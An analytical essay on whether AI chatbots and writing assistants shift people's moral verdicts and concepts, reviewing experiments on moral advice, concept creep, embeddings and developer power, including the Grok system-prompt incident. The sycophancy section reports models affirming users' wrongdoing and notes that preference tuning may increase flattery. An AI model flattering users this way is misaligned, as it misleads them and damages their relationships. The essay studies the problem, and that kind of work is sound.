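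If Horgan and Timmons are correct, a community could change its moral views and come to apply "wrong" to quite different acts, yet still mean the same thing by it. A use theorist can accept this on the grounds that people would still use "wrong" to condemn, to object and to decide what not to do. Either way, a change in which acts people call wrong is very weak evidence that "wrong" has a new meaning.

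### Words that describe and evaluate

Most moral argument also relies on more specific words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts thin words, such as "bad" and "ought", with thick ones, such as "cruel" and "selfish", which seem to describe and evaluate at once. Any sort of act can be bad, but a selfish act has to put the agent's interests ahead of other people's in some way. "Harassment" looks like a thick word because it condemns behaviour and also describes it as, roughly, unwelcome and either repeated or serious.

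Thick words such as "harassment" can change in two ways. People might start to call a single awkward compliment harassment and condemn it as strongly as stalking. Or they might apply the word to the same behaviour as before but no longer treat it as a serious accusation. Counting how often people say "harassment" can't distinguish these changes, and even listing the cases they apply it to wouldn't reveal the second.

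"Lewd" illustrates the second kind of change. Someone who rejects the sexual morality behind the word can still tell which displays other people call lewd, but she won't condemn them. Philosophers disagree about whether she has rejected part of the word's meaning. If condemnation is part of the meaning, a community that kept the word but stopped condemning such displays would have changed what it means. If condemnation is only something people usually do with the word, only their attitudes would have changed.

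The descriptive part of a thick word also makes it harder to interpret a change of mind. Suppose the suggestion about "cruel and unusual punishment" in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment led a writer to call executions cruel for the first time. She might have learned that prisoners sometimes suffer for a long time, or come to disapprove of executions more strongly. Her standard for using the word would have changed only if she now required less suffering to call something cruel.

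### Concept creep

Some moral categories were already expanding before ChatGPT. In *Concept Creep*, Haslam (2016) examined how psychology's concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice had come to cover more than they used to. He distinguishes horizontal expansion, in which a concept takes in new kinds of thing, from vertical expansion, in which it takes in milder ones. "Bullying" expands horizontally if people begin to use it for online messages as well as playground violence, and vertically if they begin to use it for a single unkind remark.

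These are good candidates for changes in meaning on either kind of theory. Other people defer to psychologists about trauma and mental disorder, so when psychologists' own concepts expand, the case is more like the community in Burge's second scenario than the man with the sore thigh. "Prejudice" is less certain, because an externalist could argue that the word always covered subtle discrimination and that people were slow to notice it.

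Haslam (2020) attributes the expansion of harm-related concepts to several causes, including greater cultural sensitivity to harm, changes in how common harm is, and deliberate attempts to change meanings for political ends. He describes consequences ranging from political polarisation to progressive social change, so an expanded concept isn't necessarily a worse one. A rise in the use of "harm" for mild cases after 2022 might only continue this earlier trend. To attribute it to language models, researchers would need to estimate how usage would have changed without the models, as they did for "delve".

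### When unethical proposals become rare

One of Haslam's causes, a change in how common harm is, has been easier to study in the laboratory. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) had 84 Harvard students act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals for experiments. The researchers had already sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical, using acceptability ratings from more than 350 American adults. In one ambiguous proposal, participants would receive a plant that causes itching but be told that it relieves itching.

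For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third throughout the session. For the others, it fell in steps from a third to about 4%, so they saw roughly two unethical proposals among the last 48 instead of 16. The second group became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals as the session went on, but the first group didn't. Similarly, in other experiments, students began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rare, and neutral faces threatening when threatening faces became rare.

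The researchers call this prevalence-induced concept change. Daniel Gilbert said in the Harvard Gazette (2018) that "solving problems causes us to expand our definitions of them". This isn't always an error. The researchers note that a shopper should become less strict about what counts as a ripe banana when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls.

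It is less certain that the students' concept of the unethical had changed, because they only pressed "approve" or "reject" and never had to call anything unethical. A student who had approved twenty proposals in a row might also have rejected the next one because she worried that she wasn't doing her job as a reviewer. In the dot experiments, the effect persisted when Levari and colleagues told people that blue dots would become rare, and even when they paid people to be consistent, but they didn't repeat these checks with the proposals. The experiment shows that people's standards for a moral decision can change within a single session without anybody arguing for the change.

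Language models could in principle set off the same process by changing which cases people see. If most parents use an assistant that makes them sound less angry, as in Röttger and colleagues' study, a head teacher will read fewer furious letters and may start to see a blunt one as abusive. This is only a prediction from Levari and colleagues' experiment with students, which didn't involve AI.

### What word embeddings can detect

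Researchers can use word embeddings to track moral words across millions of texts. Like the embeddings of whole essays, these are lists of numbers, but each word's list is based on the words that tend to appear near it. If researchers calculate the embeddings separately for older and newer texts, then align the two sets, they can measure how much a word's usual context has changed.

A simplified version needs only two neighbours. Suppose that in a school's older newsletters "injury" appears near "harm" 80 times and "feelings" 20 times, and that in the newer ones the counts are 40 and 60. A common measure of similarity, the cosine, is

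(80 × 40 + 20 × 60) / (√(80² + 20²) × √(40² + 60²)) = 4,400 / 5,946 = 0.74

where 1 would mean that the mix of neighbours was the same. Real embeddings use hundreds of numbers for each word, but the comparison works in the same way.

This is a good way to find words that have come to appear alongside very different words. "Broadcast" once described scattering seed by hand and later described radio, so the words used around it changed. In the four-way division at the start of this section, embeddings measure associations and give only indirect evidence about the other three categories.

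"Feelings" would appear near "harm" whether the newsletters now said that hurting a child's feelings is harm or still said that it isn't. A change of subject, such as a school campaign about online safety, can have the same effect. Embeddings are also likely to miss vertical expansion. In "he suffered harm at school", the words around "harm" are the same whether the boy broke his arm or felt embarrassed, so the embedding doesn't record which happened. Evaluation is also hard to detect, because "good" and "bad" appear in many of the same contexts and often have similar embeddings.

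In texts written after 2022, an AI assistant may also have chosen some of the words around "harm", so the word's embedding could change even if nobody at the school had changed how they think or speak.

### A test with 100 cases

A more informative method is to hold the cases fixed and ask people which of them a word covers. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers write 100 short descriptions of behaviour at work, and a separate panel sorts them into 30 clear cases of harassment, 40 ambiguous ones and 30 harmless ones. Then 400 office workers decide whether each description is harassment. For the next two months, half of the workers write with an ordinary assistant and half with one that uses "harassment" broadly. All 400 workers then judge the same descriptions again.

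| Average number called harassment | Before, both groups | After, ordinary assistant | After, broad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 clear cases | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 40 ambiguous cases | 14 | 17 | 25 |
| 30 harmless cases | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All 100 cases | 44 | 47 | 56 |

The share rises from 44% to 56% in the group with the broad assistant. It rises by three points in the other group, perhaps because of something in the news, so the effect of the broad usage is nine points. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 cases, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about one case between groups of this size. So the assistant has almost certainly changed people's answers, but it may not have changed what they mean by "harassment".

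Participants may have changed their beliefs about the facts. One ambiguous case might describe a manager who messages a colleague every evening to ask how she is. Someone who has read that such messages often frighten people may now assume that this colleague is frightened. To test this, researchers could give a random half of each group fuller descriptions that say how the colleague felt and whether she had asked him to stop. If the effect is nine cases with the short descriptions and five with the full ones, assumptions about the facts explain about four of the nine.

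People may also use a harsher word because they disapprove of the behaviour more than they did before. Researchers should therefore ask people to rate how wrong each act is, from 0 to 100, and compare acts with equal ratings. Suppose that, among acts rated around 50, people called 30% harassment before the experiment and 45% afterwards. They would then have become readier to use the word at the same level of disapproval. This check isn't perfect, because calling something harassment may make it seem worse. And if condemnation is part of what "harassment" means, attitude and meaning can't be fully separated.

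Participants' wish to please the researchers is easier to control for. A different research team could ask the questions weeks later in a survey about something else, with "harassment" as one of many words. A third group whose assistant uses the word narrowly would also help. If people are only guessing what the researchers want, hiding the purpose should shrink the effect in both directions.

The mix of cases can by itself shift people's standards, as the ethics-board experiment showed. Both rounds therefore need the same proportions of clear, ambiguous and harmless cases, in random order.

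Suppose three of the nine cases remain after all this. The researchers could then show people their employer's definition of harassment, which excludes those three, much as the doctor corrected his patient in Burge's example. Some will reply that they were mistaken, like the man with the sore thigh. They had a new conception of harassment but still meant the word in its old sense. Others will insist that the definition is out of date. If most of their colleagues come to agree, including those who never used the assistant, a use theorist would conclude that the word has changed its meaning. An externalist like Burge would also ask whether lawyers and personnel departments had changed their usage. Whose usage matters could depend on whom people ask, since anyone who asks a chatbot whether something counts as harassment is treating it partly as an expert.

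## Has any study shown models changing moral judgments or moral concepts?

People who read a chatbot's answer to a moral question often adopt it, even when the chatbot gives other people the opposite answer. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT two weeks after its release whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They varied only the wording of the question, and the answers were sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

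A week later, the researchers recruited 1,851 US residents, showed each of them one of these answers and then asked about a trolley dilemma. In the "bridge" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people say that pushing him is wrong. But 63% of those who had read ChatGPT's argument for sacrificing him said that pushing him was right, compared with 25% of those who had read its argument against. When the researchers attributed the same answers to "a moral advisor", the gap was wider (72% compared with 17%), though the increase could be due to chance.

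Everyone in the study received advice, so these gaps show the combined effect of advice in opposite directions. The effect of advice in either direction alone must be smaller. The analysis also covers only the 767 people who later identified both the advisor and the advice correctly. Some people who rejected the advice might have misremembered it as agreeing with their own judgment, and excluding them would make the advice look more influential than it was.

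Krügel and colleagues also concluded that people underestimate this influence, because 80% said they would have given the same verdict without the advice. That figure alone doesn't show this, because if 44% would have approved of pushing the stranger with no advice, ChatGPT's answers need only have changed the verdicts of about 19% of people, and 20% admitted to a change. People's reports of what their verdicts would have been without advice are better evidence. If they could tell when the advice had swayed them, these hypothetical verdicts should have been the same whichever advice they had read. Instead, they differed between the groups, in most cases by about as much as the actual verdicts.

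### Advice without reasons

People might follow a chatbot's advice because the chatbot can argue for it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* by removing the arguments from two of ChatGPT's answers and leaving only the sentence of advice. The experiment used the bridge dilemma and ran in May 2023, and 1,269 people passed the same memory checks. The table shows how many said that pushing the stranger was right.

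| Source and form of advice | Advised to sacrifice one | Advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, advice only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, advice only | 78% | 19% |

The arguments made no detectable difference. Krügel and colleagues think people find the dilemma so uncomfortable that they welcome any way out of it, then justify the verdict to themselves afterwards. It's also possible that people doing a five-minute online task, with no stake in a strange case, took the advice as a hint. In both accounts, they adopted a verdict on one case. The experiment gives no evidence that the advice would have changed how they judged other cases, let alone what they meant by "right".

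ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on the trolley problem by the time the researchers wrote up this experiment, but models can still produce counterarguments on request. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants gave a verdict and then read a model's case against it. About 32% reversed their verdict on diverting the trolley with a switch, and 37% reversed it on pushing a stranger in front of the trolley. The study had no group that read counterarguments from a person, so it can't show whether the model was more persuasive than a person would have been. Some participants might also have changed their answer just because they had to give it twice.

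To find out whether people take on an advisor's general outlook, researchers would have to give them advice on many dilemmas and look for a pattern. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice to military cadets, recommends such repeated studies for that reason.

### Twenty dilemmas and a two-week wait

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closest to such a test. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, which forbid certain acts whatever the benefit, and the other from utilitarian principles, which favour whatever produces the most wellbeing. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

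The researchers used a method called process dissociation to score the two moral leanings separately. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a large benefit, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both principles reject the act. The usual formulas are

utilitarian score = share of harms rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large

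deontological score = share of harms rejected when the benefit is large / (1 − utilitarian score)

Suppose a woman rejects nine of the ten harms that bring a small benefit and six of the ten that bring a large one. Her utilitarian score is 0.3 and her deontological score is 0.6 divided by 0.7, or 0.86. After talking to the utilitarian chatbot, she still rejects nine of the small-benefit harms but only three of the large-benefit ones. Her utilitarian score doubles to 0.6, while her deontological score falls only to 0.75. We couldn't tell from a simple count of her verdicts whether she now cared more about consequences or less about rules.

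The real scores appear below in standardized form, so zero is close to the overall average and one unit is roughly a standard deviation.

| Score and chatbot | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological score, deontological chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological score, utilitarian chatbot | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian score, utilitarian chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
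| Utilitarian score, deontological chatbot | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |

Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle. After two weeks, about 72% of the deontological rise and 81% of the utilitarian rise remained. The first study had no control group, but practice alone can't explain why the two groups' scores changed differently. A second study, with 274 people, included a control group who judged alone. Compared with that group, people with the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on the deontological measure, and those with the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.67 higher on the utilitarian one.

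Lyu and colleagues interpret the lasting shift as internalization, meaning that people adopted the principles as their own. This is doubtful mainly because the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas. People had exchanged about 49 messages with their chatbot, or two to three per dilemma, and may have remembered some of the verdicts they reached. If they remembered all 20, their scores would be the same as if their moral outlook had changed. New dilemmas at the follow-up would have helped to distinguish memory from a change in outlook. The second study did include policy proposals that people hadn't discussed, but its evidence of an effect on views of those proposals depends partly on a correlation between moral scores and policy views. Random assignment doesn't establish that one caused the other.

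The study also does not show whether people changed their values or their beliefs about the facts. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject a harmful act in a dilemma because they doubt it would save anyone. A chatbot that made the rescue sound more certain could change their verdict without changing what they valued.

Even so, this is the best evidence so far that talking to a model can change a general moral attitude. The study also resembles a test of a moral category, since people judged whether the same acts were "appropriate" before and after talking to the model, and their answers changed. But "appropriate" is a thin word, like "bad", so people can change their minds about which acts it fits without changing what they mean by it.

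A smaller experiment found larger shifts. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings and four with a control chatbot. The first chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, as instructed, by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations. Two weeks later, the effects had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1 standard deviations. The control chatbot had no effect.

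Effects this large from 53 people need replication, especially because they grew, whereas those in the larger study shrank. The change also didn't extend to the punishment people thought the acts deserved. If people had come to see an act as much worse, they might also want a harsher penalty, although they can have other reasons to oppose harsh punishment. Despite the paper's title, the result fits a change in how people judged particular scenarios better than a change in their general moral values.

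### Chatbots that take the user's side

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose which moral position people would encounter. An ordinary chatbot may instead tend to agree with whoever is using it, which researchers call sycophancy.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 11 models and then tested its effect on people. *Science* published the study in March 2026, after a preprint in October 2025. Myra Cheng, the lead author, told Stanford University (2026) that "by default, AI advice does not tell people that they're wrong". One source of test cases was a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected 2,000 posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models affirmed the writers' actions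 in 51% of them. The human rate for these posts is 0% only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models did so considerably more often.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half had a chatbot that took their side about as often as leading commercial models do, and half had one that disapproved of what they had done. People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves roughly 5.2 on a seven-point scale of how "in the right" they were, compared with 4.2 for the others. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

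The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. People may be easier to sway about a conflict they have only imagined. As in the trolley studies, whether people believed the reply came from a person or a machine made no difference to their judgments. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had read the flattering advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

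None of the three experiments included a neutral chatbot because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. So the one-point difference could come from the flattering chatbot making people surer of themselves, the critical one making them doubt themselves, or both. The comparison is still useful to someone deciding whether to consult a typical chatbot or a candid friend, but it probably overstates how much flattery changes the view they would have reached alone.

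The study shows a change in how users judged one case, their own conduct. To find out whether flattery also changes people's standards, researchers could ask the same participants to judge a stranger who had done the same thing. If they excused the stranger too, they might have become more lenient about that kind of act in general, whereas excusing only themselves would mean their standard hadn't changed.

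Flattery is also unlikely to change the shared meaning of a moral word, because it pushes people in different directions. If the mother and the head teacher each describe their dispute to a flattering chatbot, she becomes surer that the school's rule is unfair and he becomes surer that it isn't. They may find it harder to settle the dispute, but the shared meaning of "unfair" hasn't become closer to how either of them uses the word.

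However, the effect could persist through repeated use. Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them. If human raters react the same way during preference tuning, the training will make models more flattering.

### Do models have a moral outlook to pass on?

For models to move a whole community's moral judgments in one direction, their advice would have to lean consistently that way. One possible lean is a bias towards inaction. In the preprint *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. In their first study, GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. The models endorsed inaction more often than the people did.

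In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models, unlike the people, also tended to answer "no" regardless of how the question was worded. For example, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to continue a treatment and when asked whether to stop it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases also appeared in more naturalistic dilemmas.

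*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested more models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend will put it down if the driver asks. In the second, the friend is about to put it down unless the driver stops him. A model that favours putting the deer down should answer "yes" to asking and "no" to stopping him. Answering "no" both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, so a model that does this seems to favour inaction whatever happens to the deer.

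The share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for a small version of Google's Gemma 3. Among five further models, it ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 25% for GLM-4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%. These rates are higher than they would be for typical dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which ethical theories conflict. The original eight models averaged 30% on the selected pairs and about 12% on a sample of the others.

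The design also can't distinguish a model that prefers inaction from one that tends to say "no", because "no" means inaction in every scenario. Cheung and colleagues had found both tendencies, so some of what Lee and colleagues measured may be only a tendency to say "no". The models had to answer without giving reasons. When the researchers let them reason step by step, the average fell from 30% to 14%, but the share of pairs with two "yes" answers rose from 6% to 14%. People usually see a model's advice with its reasoning, so they probably encounter less of this bias than the headline figures suggest.

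Models also differ from people in how serious they rate different kinds of wrongdoing. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a theory that sorts moral concerns into groups such as care, fairness and loyalty. On average, models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. If users adopted these ratings, they might come to see hurting someone's feelings as more serious and betraying their group as less serious. But models and people ranked the groups in roughly the same order, and the human ratings date from 2015, so part of the gap could reflect a change in people since then.

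Any such lean may not last. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. The measurements are also fragile. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that verdicts on the same conflict depended heavily on whose point of view the story was told from.

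If a model's moral verdict depends on incidental details of wording, it will push some users one way and some the other, as ChatGPT did with the trolley problem. Many people could then change their minds while the community's average opinion stayed the same. The model's influence could add up over time only if its verdicts leaned the same way despite changes in wording and in the model itself, and there is still little evidence of such a consistent lean.

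### Moral words in AI text

People could also pick up a moral outlook from the words in AI text, without asking for advice. To test this, we would first need to know whether models use words such as "unfair", "abuse" and "consent" more often than people do, or apply them to different things.

Sourati and colleagues provide some related evidence. They measured how strongly people's use of pronouns, emotion words and other categories correlated with their concern for fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and care, before and after models rewrote their texts. These correlations were weak, at around 0.1. They help show whether a text's style still reveals its writer's moral concerns, but they don't measure what the text describes as unfair, or how often.

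Researchers could make a direct comparison by having models edit a set of complaints, then recording every act that the original and edited versions describe with a moral word. The mother's letter suggests one possible result, which is that assistants regularly turn "this is unfair" into a sentence about wellbeing. Head teachers would then see fewer accusations of unfairness.

### Two readings of the gap

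These experiments provide evidence that using a model can change people's moral verdicts, and some evidence that it can change a general attitude. None asked people, before and after using a model, which acts a descriptive moral word such as "harm", "harassment" or "consent" covers, so they provide no evidence that models change the boundaries of moral categories. None followed people's moral judgments for more than two weeks after the conversation.

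This could be because models don't have that effect. People learn what "harassment" covers from colleagues, courts and employers as well as from chatbots, and those other sources will often correct an unusual use. The trolley advice worked equally well without reasons, which suggests that people can accept a verdict without adopting the thinking behind it. In the experiment with 53 people, even a large change in moral ratings did not extend to punishment.

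Another possibility is that the effect exists but researchers haven't used a design that could detect it. Psychology's harm-related concepts expanded over decades, so a two-week study would have missed almost all of the change. Comparing users with non-users would also understate a change that users had passed on to non-users.

Small changes would also be hard to detect. Suppose an assistant leads people to count one more act in every 100 as harassment, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 acts. Researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Lyu and colleagues had about 60 per group in their first study and calculated that they could reliably detect differences of 0.45 standard deviations, or four to five acts in this example.

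The existing results would look much the same whichever of these readings was true. As a first test, researchers could repeat the study by Lyu and colleagues with an ordinary chatbot as well as the two programmed ones. Six months later, they could give participants new dilemmas and ask them to sort a list of acts into harm and not harm.

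## Does this influence give AI developers power over shared moral language?

Suppose all the parents at a school write with the same AI assistant, and for two years it rewrites "this is unfair" as sentences about wellbeing. If nobody at the company that develops the assistant chose this, the assistant has only influenced how the parents argue. If the company can pick a word and get parents to use it less, it has some control over their language. If the company can do this whenever it likes, without answering to the parents or anyone acting for them, it may dominate them, even when it isn't using that power.

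### Imposing a view of a concept

The philosopher Shields (2021), in *Conceptual Domination*, thinks many people who argue over what "torture" or "speech" should cover want a particular answer because it suits them. He criticises philosophers' tendency to assume that everyone in these disputes is looking for the best answer. He calls it conceptual domination when people use institutions to impose a view of a concept because it serves interests of theirs unrelated to getting the concept right.

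Shields's main example is a 2002 memo in which US government lawyers said that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure. Under that definition, interrogators could waterboard prisoners. The lawyers worked in secret and left out an American case in which a court had upheld law officers' convictions for waterboarding. The memo's author, Jay Bybee, said he had acted in good faith. Shields replies that people can be wrong about their own motives.

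Since motives are hard to observe, Shields looks for four kinds of evidence: very poor reasoning, the use of authority to cut discussion short, unwillingness to face informed critics, and silence about one's own interests. None of these is conclusive. Some groups can also exclude people without dominating them. Cell biologists, for example, can define cell death without consulting the public. But when voters decide in a referendum what "marriage" covers, all of them are entitled to a say. "Harm" and "fair" are presumably like "marriage" in this respect, so a company that settled their use in private would exclude people who have a right to take part.

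Little of the influence described so far counts as conceptual domination in Shields's sense, because such domination requires an aim. For example, nobody seems to have intended to spread the word "delve".

### Power that nobody uses

Shields builds on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated when institutions keep them from having a say in the conditions of their actions. Philip Pettit's account of freedom, part of a tradition called republicanism, supports a broader objection that doesn't depend on anyone's aims.

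Philip Pettit thinks people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis", a view called freedom as non-domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates it with a well-meaning slave owner who mostly leaves his slaves alone. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you, these slaves would be fairly free. Pettit thinks they aren't free, because their owner could start whipping them tomorrow.

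Together, the two accounts define conceptual domination more broadly, as one party's unaccountable power to decide which concepts others must use. Evidence that a developer could change the meaning of "harm", and that nobody could hold it to account, would be enough to support an objection to this power, even without evidence that the meaning has changed or that a developer has ever tried to change it.

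That standard is still demanding, because a developer's power over moral language depends on how people respond to what its models write, and only research on people can establish that. A slave owner's power, by contrast, is written into law, so anyone can verify it without waiting for him to use it.

Some critics, including Robert Goodin and Ian Carter, argue that non-domination is just security against interference. If they are right, the capacity to interfere matters only to the extent that someone is likely to use it, so a developer's incentives and record would matter too. Pettit replies that slaves with an exceptionally kind owner are unlikely to face interference but are still under his power.

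Power dominates only if it is also arbitrary, which in this debate means uncontrolled. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob has power over her, but on terms she set. Some republicans would count a developer's power as controlled if it reliably followed rules that everyone knew. Others would require that the people affected share control of it.

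### What one instruction can do

A few companies run the chatbots that most people use, and ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users. A developer can change how its chatbot responds to every user by retraining the model or, more quickly, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation.

On 14 May 2025, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI edited the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In one example from Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Grok responded to a request to confirm a baseball player's salary by explaining the claims and an anti-apartheid song. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of the replies. xAI said an employee had made an unauthorized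 change, according to the Associated Press's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025).

The instruction doesn't seem to have redefined "genocide", which is a moral word as well as a legal one. In the reply about the baseball player, Grok called the claim "highly debated", although South Africa's government says there is no evidence of persecution, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025). So the change affected framing, through which claims people encountered and how open to debate those claims seemed.

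The Grok incident shows that one person can, in a single morning, change what a chatbot tells a very large public, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Grok's replies were so out of place that people noticed at once and posted screenshots. An instruction to describe complaints in terms of wellbeing would be much harder to spot. In the writing experiments, most people didn't notice that the assistant was one-sided, and warnings didn't reduce its effect. Models that researchers had instructed to take a side also shifted people's political opinions and moral verdicts. So there is good evidence that developers can change what their models write, and fair evidence that they could use this to change people's opinions and verdicts, at least for a while. Nobody has shown that developers could change the shared meaning of a moral word.

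Developers can't precisely control the effect of an instruction either. After further changes in July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". An expert quoted in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) said that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. If a company can't predict how a sentence will affect its own chatbot, it probably can't predict how that sentence will affect the way a billion people use the word "harm".

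The incident also shows how weak the controls on such a power can be. xAI had a review process, but the May change bypassed it. The company had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). After the May incident, xAI published its system prompts, which lets outsiders check them, but only if the published versions are complete. In July, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a system prompt containing a sentence that the programmer Simon Willison couldn't find in the published history. He thought xAI was updating the history by hand and recommended automating the updates.

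### The lock-in hypothesis

Models might also entrench certain views without any developer intending it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which models learn from people, people adopt some of what the models tell them, and developers train new models on what those people write and prefer. They suspect that repeating this loop reduces the variety of beliefs until one belief dominates and becomes very hard to dislodge, a state they call lock-in.

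In one mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The AI system combines everyone's estimates, giving more weight to confident people, and sends the result back. Each person then combines it with their own measurements.

People go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a woman's early measurements are too high. Her estimate slightly raises the AI system's estimate, which she then takes as independent support for her own. She becomes more confident and reports this to the AI system, which passes her confidence on to everyone else.

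Whether the loop gets out of hand depends on how far each side trusts the other. Let λ₁ be the AI system's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI system, where 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value and 0.1 means discounting it to a tenth. The group locks in to a false answer if

number of people × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both kinds of trust at 0.2, the product is 4 (100 × 0.2 × 0.2). If everyone's confidence rises by one unit, the AI system's confidence rises by 20 (100 × 0.2 × 1). Each person's confidence then rises by another 4 (0.2 × 20), and by another 16 after the next round trip. New measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so this feedback outgrows them, and the group becomes certain of whatever answer its early errors led it towards. If both kinds of trust are 0.05, the product is 0.25 (100 × 0.05 × 0.05). Each round trip then adds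 a quarter as much confidence as the one before, and everyone eventually finds the right answer.

With 100 people, trust only slightly above 0.1 in both directions is enough for lock-in, because the AI system adds up everybody's confidence. If it came closer to averaging their views and gave each person a weight of 0.01, the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would happen only if people trusted the AI system more than they trusted themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as a group grows. They also leave out conversations between people, who might correct one another.

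### Simulated people and real chat logs

The researchers then simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum and an authority they all consulted. The authority read everyone's opinions and sent back a summary, and the simulated people updated their views. One topic was whether people would remember the US Supreme Court judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions began in two opposing camps with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all were around 0.9. The other three topics also ended near one extreme.

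Opinions moved to an extreme, whereas one might expect them to settle near the middle if the authority had only summarised the group. This suggests that GPT-4.1 Nano's leanings, or its way of summarising, pushed them there. The simulated people may also have agreed more readily than real people would, because the same model played everyone. They received no new evidence about the topics and were told how far to trust the authority.

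To look for the loop in real life, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with OpenAI models over a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. To measure variety, they took pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch that contained both. The score rises with the size of that branch, from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, if the smallest branch containing each pair held 100 concepts, the score would be 0.5.

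The researchers focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The variety of these concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also tested whether the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, it turned downwards at all three switches they could study. But for one switch, four of the five alternative measures showed no statistically significant decline. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

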